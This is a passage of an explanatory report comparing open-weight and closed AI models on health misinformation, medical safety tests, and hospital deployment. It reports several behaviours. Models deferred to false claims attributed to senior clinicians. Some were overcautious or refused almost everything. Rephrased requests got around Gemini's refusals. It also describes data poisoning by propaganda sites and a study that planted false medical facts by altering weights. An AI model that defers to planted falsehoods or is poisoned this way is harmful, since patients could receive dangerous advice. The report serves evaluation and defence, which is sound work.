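| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 |

Gemini's result shows why a test should phrase requests in several ways. It blocked every direct request, so a test that used only those might have rated it as safe as ChatGPT and Claude. Even a service with no failures in the test may sometimes fail. If the 90 prompts were a random sample of such requests, a service that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing them all. The prompts were also only in English, and in earlier work cited by the paper, chatbots gave less accurate health answers in other languages.

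Meta AI, the only service with an open-weight model, came last. The audit cannot show that openness was the reason, because it includes only one open-weight model and the results of the five closed ones range from 0 to 60. ChatGPT and Copilot had results of 0 and 60, although both ran closed OpenAI models from the GPT-5 family, so publishing weights cannot explain the difference between them. The newer of the two models may have been better trained, or Microsoft's instructions and filters for Copilot may have been weaker than OpenAI's for ChatGPT.

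The audit also provides little evidence about a downloaded copy of Llama 4, which lacks any instructions and filters Meta adds to its own service. Whoever runs the copy writes their own instructions, as the researchers did in the earlier study. The copy could therefore give worse answers than Meta AI, or better ones if Meta's instructions encourage the model to play along with stories.

Hosted services also change. Copilot rejected every direct request for health disinformation in a similar test in 2023, but accepted almost half in 2025. ChatGPT and Gemini improved over the same period. The audit's scores may therefore be accurate only until the next update.

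To isolate the effect of openness, researchers would have to run the same prompts on one model in three conditions: inside the developer's own service, as an unaltered download, and as a download fine-tuned to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the service's instructions and filters, and comparing the last two would show how much of the model's safety training a determined person can undo. A regulator could ask a developer for all three results before a release.

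### How open release could reduce falsehoods

Open models also help people fight misinformation, and the oldest example is detection tools. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 partly so that others could learn to recognise its writing. It also released a detector that caught about 95% of that writing. The detector's accuracy depended heavily on the method used to pick words from the model's probabilities, and training it on text produced in several ways made it more reliable. Researchers who have the weights can generate this training text themselves, in any quantity and with any settings.

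OpenAI considered a 95% detection rate too low for a detector to work alone. For example, suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing (an invented figure). It would catch 95 of the AI articles but also flag 495 written by people, so only 16% of the flagged articles would be by AI. OpenAI also acknowledged that publishing the detector helped people evade it, because they can test their text against it before posting. Even a perfect detector would not identify misinformation, since people also write falsehoods without AI and use AI to write things that are true.

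Publishing a model's training data could help developers remove propaganda from it. Recorded Future warns that Russian networks now try to influence chatbots as well as readers, by filling the web with articles that developers may collect as training text. Dougan has stated this aim openly. Recorded Future has published the addresses of CopyCop's websites, so anyone could search the training data of a fully open model such as Olmo 3 for them and tell the developer what to remove. Only the companies that make Llama and GPT can search those models' training data. A search could miss false claims that reached the data through other sites, and it would not protect a chatbot that looks up CopyCop's articles on the web while it answers.

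The third benefit is for people whose languages commercial developers neglect. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted that models trained on many languages can transfer what they learn from one to another, so people with an open copy may be able to adapt it to a language with few texts. Tse and colleagues list this among the advantages of open weights. A health ministry could, for example, fine-tune a model to answer questions about vaccines in a language that the large chatbots handle badly. But propagandists benefit from the same ability. In 2025 CopyCop started publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

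These benefits are plausible, but none of the studies and threat reports described here measured whether publishing a model's weights reduced the amount of misinformation in circulation. Modi and colleagues counted false answers in a test, and Recorded Future and OpenAI counted websites, posts and views. Measuring the effect would require a comparison. For example, researchers could follow a set of false health claims in several similar languages, only some of which gain a good local model after an open release, and check whether fewer people repeat or believe the claims a year later in the languages that gained one. They would also have to separate the effect of the model from the effects of new platform rules, fact-checking and events in the news. Until someone does this, claims by developers that an open release will reduce misinformation, or by critics that it will cause more, are predictions.

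## How to test whether open medical models give safer answers

A medical model can hurt a patient without anyone intending it, for example by missing a heart attack or recommending water for a newborn. Researchers use five kinds of test to find such errors. Tests lower in this table resemble real care more closely and generally cost more to run.

| Test | What it can show about harm | What it misses |
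|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Gaps in medical knowledge | Errors on problems that come without a list of possible answers |
| Difficult diagnostic cases | Whether the model thinks of the right disease | Facts that nobody has gathered for it, and often errors in treatment |
| Patients' questions | Dangerous statements in the answers | Whether patients act on them |
| Notes with a planted falsehood | Whether the model accepts other people's errors | Whether staff notice the error anyway |
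| Trials with people | What people decide after using the model | Effects on health, unless the trial follows real patients |

### Exam questions

Developers like exam questions because a computer can mark thousands of them against an answer key. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 open-weight models, with between half a billion and 671 billion weights, on 326,100 questions. Nearly all the questions were in Chinese, with only 453 in English, and most came from Chinese medical exams, from the basic licence up to the grade of chief physician.

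A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion weights averaged 81.8% across the 93 sets of questions. It scored 97% on questions from the American licensing exam, where the pass mark for humans is about 60%. Models trained to reason step by step beat general-purpose ones by 20 to 40 percentage points, and a reasoning model with only 14 billion weights did about as well as very large general-purpose models. A hospital with modest computers could use these results to draw up a shortlist of models.

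Bi and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results do not show whether open models are safer than closed ones. The exam questions came from published practice material and past papers, so some models may have seen them in training. In one set, which is relevant to misinformation, the models had to sort 8,330 health claims from social media, magazines and popular science websites into true and false. But 5,095 of the claims were false, so a model that labelled every claim false would score 61%.

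Models that score well on exams can still make serious errors on practical tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, every model answered more than 95% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the same models interpreted hearing tests, 95 of their 268 answers contained a critical error. Bi and colleagues regard exam results as evidence of knowledge and reasoning, and call for clinical trials, a safety assessment and regulatory approval before anyone uses a model in patient care.

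### Difficult diagnostic cases

The best-known evidence that an open model can match a closed one comes from a Harvard Medical School study, *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025). It tested Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open-weight model, on 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that an earlier study had used to test GPT-4. Each model had to list possible diagnoses, and two physicians scored the lists.

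Llama's list included the correct diagnosis in 49 of the 70 cases (70%) and GPT-4's in 45 (64%). Llama put the correct diagnosis first in 41% of cases and GPT-4 in 37%. The difference in how often the lists included the correct diagnosis could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), and a study like this with only 70 cases would usually miss a true difference of ten percentage points. The results support the conclusion that the two models were roughly comparable, but not that Llama was better.

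Because Llama might have seen the original 70 cases in training, Buckley and colleagues also gave it 22 cases that appeared after its main training ended. It listed the correct diagnosis in 16 of them (73%), so memory probably does not explain its result. *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases*, Harvard's announcement by Gaige, describes a comparison on 92 cases, but GPT-4 answered only the original 70. GPT-4 was also older. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and the Harvard team tested Llama in August 2024.

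Both models worked from a polished summary in which an expert had already gathered the relevant facts. Neither model had to recommend what to do for the patient, so the test could not detect dangerous treatment advice.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test that does cover treatment. They used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and kept the gaps and distracting details. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do, so a model could lose points for recommending a harmful action or for leaving out a necessary one.

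The team tested 20 notable models and four AI tools that search medical literature, including systems from 2026. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused it in 37%, so even the worst system was better than no action. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which an exam cannot detect if it lists the right action among the options. The literature-searching tools did better than a group consisting of the best open-weight model and the best model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Safety can therefore depend on what a company builds around a model as well as on the model itself.

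In other tests from 2026, closed models were more accurate but not clearly safer. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), where models choose clinical actions as a general practitioner would, Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed the most cases correctly (70.0%), and GPT-5.4 had the best treatment score. But the closed models tended to be overconfident. Kimi K2.6 and Huatuo-o1, both open-weight, were overcautious, which can also hurt patients by delaying treatment. The three largest open models did not have consistently fewer safety failures than models less than a tenth of their size.

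*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a similar gap in accuracy for cancer treatment decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372, while the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 0.325 and cost less than a fifth as much to test. Several open models usually reached the same verdicts, which the paper describes as a more predictable safety profile. That predictability helps auditors, but models that agree can also make the same mistakes.

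### Questions from patients

Patients rarely describe their problems as completely as medical journals do. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues assembled 222 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" In late 2024 they put each question to four public chatbots. A physician who did not know which chatbot wrote each answer judged whether it was acceptable, and marked it unsafe if following it could harm a patient.

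The physicians found problems most often in the answers of Llama, the only open-weight model (43.2%), followed by GPT-4o (31.5%), Gemini (27.5%) and Claude (21.6%). But they rated nearly the same share of Llama's and GPT-4o's answers unsafe (13.1% and 13.5%, a difference of one answer out of 222), compared with 5.0% of Claude's.

Some of the unsafe answers could have killed a child. GPT-4o suggested giving water to a constipated baby, which can cause a fatal salt imbalance in young infants. Gemini said a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk from the affected breast. The most common fault was failing to ask the patient for more information. All four chatbots gave a problematic answer to a question about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is.

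Only one physician judged each answer, and nobody knows how often doctors would give unsafe answers to the same questions. Draelos and colleagues also tested Llama through Meta's website rather than testing a copy that a hospital might run. Meta replaced Llama 3.0 with Llama 3.1 during the study, so 15 of the answers came from the older version.

Small samples make it hard to rank models by safety. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* covers 300 answers about painful nerve damage in diabetes, 60 from each of five chatbots. The share of unsafe or potentially unsafe answers ranged from 5% (three answers) for ChatGPT to 15% (nine answers) for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The differences among the five were not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference in safety.

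Testing a model with a single question also doesn't show what happens when a patient persists. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested each model in 50 conversations with a user who planned to treat themselves. The percentages below are based on physicians' judgements.

| Model | Weights | Unsafe first answer | Unsafe at some point in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 14% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 18% | 50% |
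| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 18% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 18% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Closed | 32% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 54% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | 24% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 28% | 100% |

Both open-weight models ranked near the bottom, but a closed model came last and another did about as badly as Llama. DeepSeek V4-Pro's first answers were nearly as safe as those of the larger Claude and GPT models, but it gave unsafe advice at some point in almost every conversation. A hospital that tests only first answers could therefore choose the wrong model.

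### Notes with a planted falsehood

Hospitals also use models to read documents that may contain mistakes. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested whether 20 open and closed models would recognise false claims in the text they received. They used more than 3.4 million prompts and, unlike researchers who study deliberate disinformation, did not instruct the models to lie.

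They used three kinds of text. The first was a set of real discharge notes, and two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each, according to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation* on the trade site HealthManagement.org. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe it, and several models accepted the advice. The second was 140 examples of health misinformation that physicians picked from online forums. The third was a set of short invented cases, 300 in all according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*.

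Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, including 46.1% of those in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. Whether they accepted a claim seems to have depended partly on how medical it sounded. They were also more likely to accept a claim when the team added that a senior clinician had confirmed it, but adding that many people believed it cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points.

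*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* later tested five newer models on X-ray and other dental cases and found the same deference to authority. Their accuracy fell to 35.5% when the prompt attributed a wrong diagnosis to a specialist. Gemini was the most accurate without a misleading hint, but its accuracy fell much further than DeepSeek's. A ranking based on cases without misleading hints may therefore not hold for records that contain errors.

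The models in Omar's study varied widely in how often they accepted false claims. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% across all three kinds of text, and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives 63.6% for the worst model. Models fine-tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones, according to a journal commentary on University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* page. A hospital should therefore not assume that a model labelled as medical is better at rejecting false claims.

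Size may explain part of this. *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that models with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while most models with over 30 billion accepted less than 25%. If the medical models were also smaller, some of their poor performance was due to size rather than medical training.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes with one error each, and a model checks them all. Staff correct every error that the model flags and also read the notes themselves. Without the model, they would have caught 600 of the errors. The table applies acceptance rates from Omar's study, but the figures for what staff catch are invented.

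| Acceptance rate | Source of the rate | Errors the model accepts | Remaining if staff catch half of these | Remaining if staff catch a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | GPT-4o, all texts | 106 | 53 | 95 |
| 32% | All models, all texts | 320 | 160 | 288 |
| 46.1% | All models, discharge notes | 461 | 231 | 415 |
| 63.6% | Worst model, all texts | 636 | 318 | 572 |

If staff stay alert and catch half of the errors the model accepts, even the worst model leaves fewer errors than the 400 that staff would miss alone. If they come to trust the model and catch only a tenth, a model that accepts errors at the average rate for discharge notes leaves 415, slightly more than staff would miss without it. GPT-4o's rate for discharge notes alone may be higher than 10.6%, because the models as a group did worst on those notes.

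Two features of real work could change these results. First, Omar's neutral prompt asked the models to look for false information, whereas a doctor who wants a summary may not ask for that. Second, false alarms could lead staff to stop taking the model's warnings seriously. If a hospital also had 99,000 sound notes and the model wrongly flagged 5% of them, staff would have 4,950 false alarms to check.

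Mount Sinai suggests that hospitals and developers use the study's data to test their own models. A hospital doing this should add accurate notes to measure how often the model wrongly flags them, and should test the model with the instructions it will use in practice. The study did not measure whether patients were harmed or whether staff would have noticed the errors.

### Trials in which people use the model

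A model that gives good answers on its own may be much less useful to a patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any source and mostly searched the web.

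| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses it afterwards | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

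People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which only 34% were right, and participants were bad at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

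Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, it got better results than real people did, and its results were only weakly related to theirs. In some scenarios, the models scored above 80% on matching exam questions while fewer than 20% of participants got the answer right. But the participants were not ill, and people who are frightened or in pain might behave differently.

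Doctors benefit more from AI help. In a trial by Wu and colleagues, 101 American generalist physicians wrote better treatment plans for consultation cases with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone. But they often ignored useful recommendations from the model, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

### Could openness narrow the gap?

Publishing a model's weights does not change what patients remember to mention or how well they understand the reply. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used the open-weight Llama 3 did about as well as those who used GPT-4o. But openness could help indirectly if a hospital or another company retrained a model to get the relevant facts from patients more reliably.

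The Korean company Naver has tried this. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company retrained Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, partly on simulated consultations in which the user had left out relevant facts. These examples trained the model to ask about missing facts and to check whether the request was based on a mistake. This addresses a fault that both Draelos and Bean observed. But Naver tested the retrained model on written conversations, and Bean's trial suggests that success with simulated patients may not carry over to real ones.

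Further training can also make a model less deferential. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models illogical requests about drugs. Complying meant producing misinformation, and some models did so every time. Fine-tuning and better instructions raised the refusal rate to nearly 100%. The owner of a closed model can do the same training, and a hospital can write better instructions for it, so the main advantage of open weights here is that the hospital can train the model without waiting for the developer.

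### How old the evidence is

Nearly all the models in the main studies, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, have since been replaced by newer ones. This is typical of medical research on language models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 publications. In early 2023, publications appeared on average about four months after the release of the newest model they named. By mid-2026, the average had risen to eighteen months.

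Only 2.5% of the publications used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, and half did not specify the version. Open weights could help because researchers can repeat a trial on exactly the same model years later.

The old studies still show which kinds of failure to look for, but their error rates are not reliable estimates for a current model. For example, GPT-4o's unsafe answer rate of 13% in 2024 is no reason to expect 13% from its successors.

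*BioStudyBench* (2026) is a more recent comparison, but its 25 tasks involve analysing data from biomedical studies, not advising patients. With access to the data, closed models passed 89% of the tasks on average and open-weight models passed 70%. GPT-6 Astra passed 94.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93.3%. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, passed 81.3%, more than the closed GPT-6 Luna at 74.7%. Closed models were therefore still better at this work on average in late 2026, but not in every case.

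### Why open and closed models are hard to compare

Open and closed models usually differ in much more than whether anyone can download them. The clearest example is *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026), which found 6,233 medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT. The study tested 1,500 of these chatbots and ten open medical models on diagnostic questions from a licensing exam. It repeated each question five times and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score the answers.

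The store's chatbots averaged 0.92 out of 1 for factual accuracy and the open models 0.46. This gap isn't strong evidence against openness, because the study mostly compared small, old models with large, new ones. The ten open models came out between November 2022 and September 2024, and nine of them had between 7 and 13 billion weights, whereas the chatbots ran on OpenAI's service in 2026.

About a quarter of the store's chatbots scored 0.8 or lower, and neither the number of conversations nor the reviews had any real relation to accuracy, so popularity is not a good basis for choosing a chatbot.

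Training can change a model's scores substantially even when openness stays the same. Naver's retraining raised Gemma's score from 22.95 to 41.87 on the hardest part of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. When both versions reasoned before answering, retraining raised the score from 23.80 to 51.48, the highest of any model in the comparison, including closed ones. Both the original and the retrained model are small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, so the gain came from the training. *KMed-31B Technical Report* does not adjust these scores for the length of the answers, and longer answers have more chances to meet a grader's criteria.

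Grading can also distort a comparison. HealthBench uses a language model to check answers against criteria from physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that with Gemma as the grader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 11.6 points higher on the hardest part than OpenAI had reported, and 6.4 points lower on another part. Other differences in how the two teams ran the test may explain some of this, but either way, scores from different papers are not comparable. Draelos and colleagues add that HealthBench penalises only dangerous statements that clinicians thought of in advance.

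Refusals can raise or lower a model's safety score, depending on how a study counts them. In Omar's study, a medical model called MediPhi accepted none of the false claims because it refused to answer almost everything. Ogundoyin and colleagues, however, gave five chatbots a score of zero for declining to give medical advice. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific requests, found that closed models seemed safer largely because they refused 58% of requests, compared with 44% for open ones. When the models did answer, the two groups had similar harm scores.

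Researchers can correct for some of these differences by comparing models of the same age and size. That works well among open models, but companies often keep the size of their closed models secret. Researchers also cannot easily use statistics to separate the effects of a model from those of the service around it.

### A study that would isolate openness

Publishing a model does not change its weights, so a hosted copy and a downloaded copy with the same instructions and settings should give equally safe answers on the day of release. Openness can affect safety only through what people do with the model, such as finding faults, retraining it, removing its filters or failing to update it. A study of openness therefore has to start from one model and follow it over time.

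A group of clinics could randomly assign their staff to three versions of the same model.

1. The developer's hosted service, with its usual filters and updates.
2. A downloaded copy that nobody changes.
3. A downloaded copy that the clinics fine-tune on their own cases and update when a better version appears.

Physicians would judge each version's answers without knowing which version wrote them. They would do this at the start, after six months and after a year, with a new set of questions each time. The researchers would also record what the staff decided and what happened to the patients. To reliably tell an unsafe rate of 10% from one of 8%, they would need about 3,200 answers from each version, or somewhat fewer if all three versions answered the same questions. Draelos and colleagues had 222 answers from each chatbot.

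A trial on this scale is feasible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (primary care clinicians) to work with or without a language model. The trial included more than 9,000 patient visits in under three months, and the model cost about four cents per patient.

The clinic trial would show which arrangement is safest for hospitals' patients. It would not test whether publishing a model leads outsiders to find and fix more faults, because all three versions come from a model that is already public. To test that, a developer could train 20 models for different medical specialties, publish ten chosen at random, and offer the other ten only as a hosted service that outside testers could use freely. The same team would repair reported faults in all 20. After a year, researchers would check which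 group had improved more on questions that neither the developer nor the testers had seen.

An experiment with twenty models would detect only a large effect. If someone found a fault in a published model, the developer might also fix it in related unpublished models, which would make publication look less useful than it was. The developer would have to agree in advance to publish whichever ten models were selected, so the experiment would suit small medical models that add little to what attackers can already do.

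A hospital can run a smaller version of the clinic trial before it chooses a system. If a developer offers the same model as a service and as a download, the hospital can give both versions a few hundred of its own questions and some altered notes. Two doctors can then grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. If the downloaded copy does worse, the hospital can change that copy's instructions, filters or search tools and repeat the test.

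## How to run an open model safely in a hospital

Even if a downloaded model does as well as the hosted version in a hospital's own comparison, the hospital still has to decide whether running it is worth the work. Medical advocates of openness think it is, because otherwise a technology company controls a tool that affects patient care.

### The medical case for openness

Toma and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *Nature* in 2023. According to The Decoder's *Big Tech's race to control generative AI in healthcare raises ethical concerns*, they warned that hospitals could come to depend on closed models that are difficult to evaluate. The company could change such a model without notice, or withdraw it once it was no longer profitable. They also worried that a model trained on medical records could reconstruct personal details and reveal them to someone who asked,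 a particular danger for people with rare diseases.

Toma and colleagues proposed that hospitals, universities, doctors, patients and technology companies build open models together. The consortium would train a base model on public data. Individual hospitals could then refine it with their own patient records and share what they learned. The researchers expected this to make models more reliable, let everyone see how the models were evaluated, and make it easier to comply with privacy rules.

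Toma and colleagues acknowledged that even with access to the underlying model, it is unclear how best to assess its safety and accuracy. Open release could make the privacy problem worse. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on its records and published the weights, anyone could keep questioning a private copy until it revealed something from those records, and no provider would notice. Members of a consortium would therefore have to be careful about which weights they shared.

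Riedemann, Labonne and Gilbert (2024) argue in *The path forward for large language models in medicine is open* that medicine must build on open models because it needs models it can control. Control matters most to a company that wants regulators to approve its product as a medical device. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, a study of letters for heart patients, summarises their argument that open models offer the most viable route to approval because developers have more say over the model's design, the source of its training data and its updates, and can run it on the hospital's premises.

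A hospital that uses any open-weight model can control when it is updated and where it runs. Control over the training data requires a fully open model, because a company that builds on DeepSeek or Llama cannot tell a regulator exactly what the model learned from.

Riedemann and colleagues' claim about approval was also a prediction when they made it. In November 2024, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert listed 16 health applications based on language models that were on the market or close to it (*Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, 2025). None was approved as a medical device in the European Union or the United States.

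### When a government withdrew two models

The fear of losing a hosted model proved realistic in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

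The dispute was about cybersecurity, not medicine. A tester, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House official for AI, said the method could produce a working cyberweapon, while Anthropic said it revealed a few minor weaknesses that other public models could find too. The department lifted the order on 30 June, less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

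Toma and colleagues had expected companies to withdraw models for commercial reasons, but losing Fable 5 to a government order would have harmed a hospital that relied on it just as much. The hospital could have switched to an older Claude model or another company's, since the order covered neither. But it would have had to use the replacement untested or do without a model while it ran the tests.

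Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of a hosted American model normally stay in the United States and only access to them crosses borders. Anthropic could therefore cut its customers off quickly, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

Governments can still forbid people to use such a file. On 19 October 2026 the US government barred its agencies from using DeepSeek's AI tools, as Xinhua's *Китай раскритиковал запрет США на применение ИИ-инструментов DeepSeek* (2026) reports. If such a ban covers downloaded copies, a government hospital has to switch its copy off even though it still works.

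Every hospital therefore needs a substitute model it has already tested, and a way for staff to work without any model. A hospital that prefers a closed model can get much of the protection that Toma and colleagues wanted by keeping a downloaded open model in reserve.

### What Chinese hospitals did with DeepSeek

The largest example of hospitals running open models themselves is in China. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) reports that more than 830 hospitals had installed DeepSeek on their own premises by June 2025, including 445 tertiary hospitals, the highest grade. In a letter to a surgical journal, three neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital argue that DeepSeek reduces what they see as the main obstacles to using language models in clinics: privacy, cost and the difficulty of interpreting a model's answers (Chang, Xu and Wei, 2025, *The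 advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*).

Officials encouraged the trend but did not require it. In November 2024, three national health authorities published a guide to 84 uses of AI in health care. Wang and Zhou found no basis for a widely read claim that the government had required every tertiary hospital to adopt AI by 2025. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, the review of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals, suggests that social media added to the pressure because hospitals did not want to look backward.

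Besides diagnosis, the hospitals in that review wanted help with clinical notes (29 of 58 installations), appointments (28) and recommendations for treatment or medication (23). Chinese rules treat such software as an assistant, so a qualified doctor has to make the final diagnosis. A 2022 national rule on online care forbids prescriptions generated automatically by AI, and Hunan province issued a similar ban for pharmacies in February 2025.

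Rules on how a hospital should prepare were weaker. National regulations on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly bind the companies that supply the technology. On 29 March 2025, a group of legal and medical experts published a consensus that hospitals should first assess their clinical needs, their data and equipment, and the legal and ethical risks. This professional guidance had no legal force, and leading hospitals had announced at least 37 of the 58 installations by the time it was published.

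The hospitals reported excellent results but gave little evidence for them. Thirteen of the 58 announcements included test results, and none described the test cases or how the hospital had scored the answers.

| Task | Accuracy that hospitals reported | Accuracy in published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, checked against known answers | 90% to 100% (method not given) | 62.0% to 88.9% |
| Diagnosis, judged by clinicians | 90% to 100% (method not given) | 75.5% to 92.5% |
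| Treatment and medication | 85% to 95% | 63.9% to 87.0% |

The studies used different patients and tasks, so the gap does not prove that hospitals exaggerated. None of the 27 studies tested a model as a hospital had installed it, and their median size was 21 cases. Only one hospital quantified an operational benefit, reporting that its private copy answered in under three seconds.

None of these studies measured whether patients did better or worse. Wang and Zhou searched China's public database of court judgments and found no liability case about medical AI software. Reports of a patient in Shanghai who nearly died after an AI misdiagnosis, and of a 3 million yuan lawsuit in Beijing, turned out to be invented. The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of safety, because a patient may never learn that a doctor consulted a model. Even so, more hospitals were developing their own language models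 by October 2026, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026).

### The hospital's seven steps

A hospital that downloads a model takes over much of the preparation and maintenance that a company selling a hosted medical product would do, but it can also do that work differently.

| Step | What openness makes easier | Duty that moves to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
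| Choose a version and its source | Comparing many models of different sizes | Matching the model to the task |
| Verify the copy | Comparing the file with the developer's original | Repeating the check whenever the file changes |
| Test it on local cases | Using real records without sending them away | Deciding what result is good enough |
| Keep patient data on site | Running the model inside the hospital's network | Securing the computers and the logs |
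| Fix the version | Keeping the same weights for years | Controlling the software and instructions around them |
| Watch for errors | Repeating a failed case on exactly the same model | Collecting reports and deciding when to stop |
| Plan updates | Choosing when to switch | Learning about faults and testing the replacement |

### Choosing a version and its source

Hospitals that say they use DeepSeek-R1 may be running very different models. The full version has 671 billion weights. The smaller "distilled" versions are separate, somewhat less capable models that the developer trained to imitate the full one. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines which versions hospitals chose in early 2025 and estimates what each cost to run.

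| Weights | Estimated cost per year (yuan) | Used by leading hospitals | Used by other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 50,000 to 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 billion | 100,000 to 300,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 70 billion | 400,000 to 1 million | 1 | 4 |
| 671 billion | At least 2 million | 5 | 2 |

The table covers six leading hospitals that named a version and ten others. It counts two hospitals twice because each ran two versions. Hardware and models have changed since then, so the relative costs are more useful than the amounts. Some of the team work for Digital Health China Technologies, which builds such systems for hospitals.

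Lv and colleagues estimate that 90% of routine medical tasks are text processing, and they question whether these need the most expensive hardware. A hospital should therefore choose the task first and then the smallest model that does it safely. It also has to check that any published test result is for the version it plans to install. In the review of leading hospitals, 32 of the 58 announcements did not name a version.

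Freyer and colleagues advise against building health applications on models whose developers do not intend them for health care. That would rule out most language models, including gpt-oss for diagnosis and treatment. A hospital that uses one anyway cannot rely on the developer's tests and needs its own evidence. It should download the model from the developer's official page, because anyone can alter a model and upload it under a similar name.

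### Verifying the copy

An altered copy of an open model can look normal and still give dangerous advice. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed about 1% of the weights in several open models to plant false medical facts, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar. The models repeated the falsehoods even when the team reworded the questions, but their general command of language did not get worse. One altered model, a version of Llama 3, changed its answers to 36% of a set of medical exam questions on which the team had planted falsehoods. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

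A hospital can detect this kind of tampering without understanding the weights. It uses a standard program to calculate the file's hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if someone alters even one weight. It then compares this hash with the one the developer publishes. The hospital should get the published hash directly from the developer, since whoever altered the file could also have altered a hash posted alongside it.

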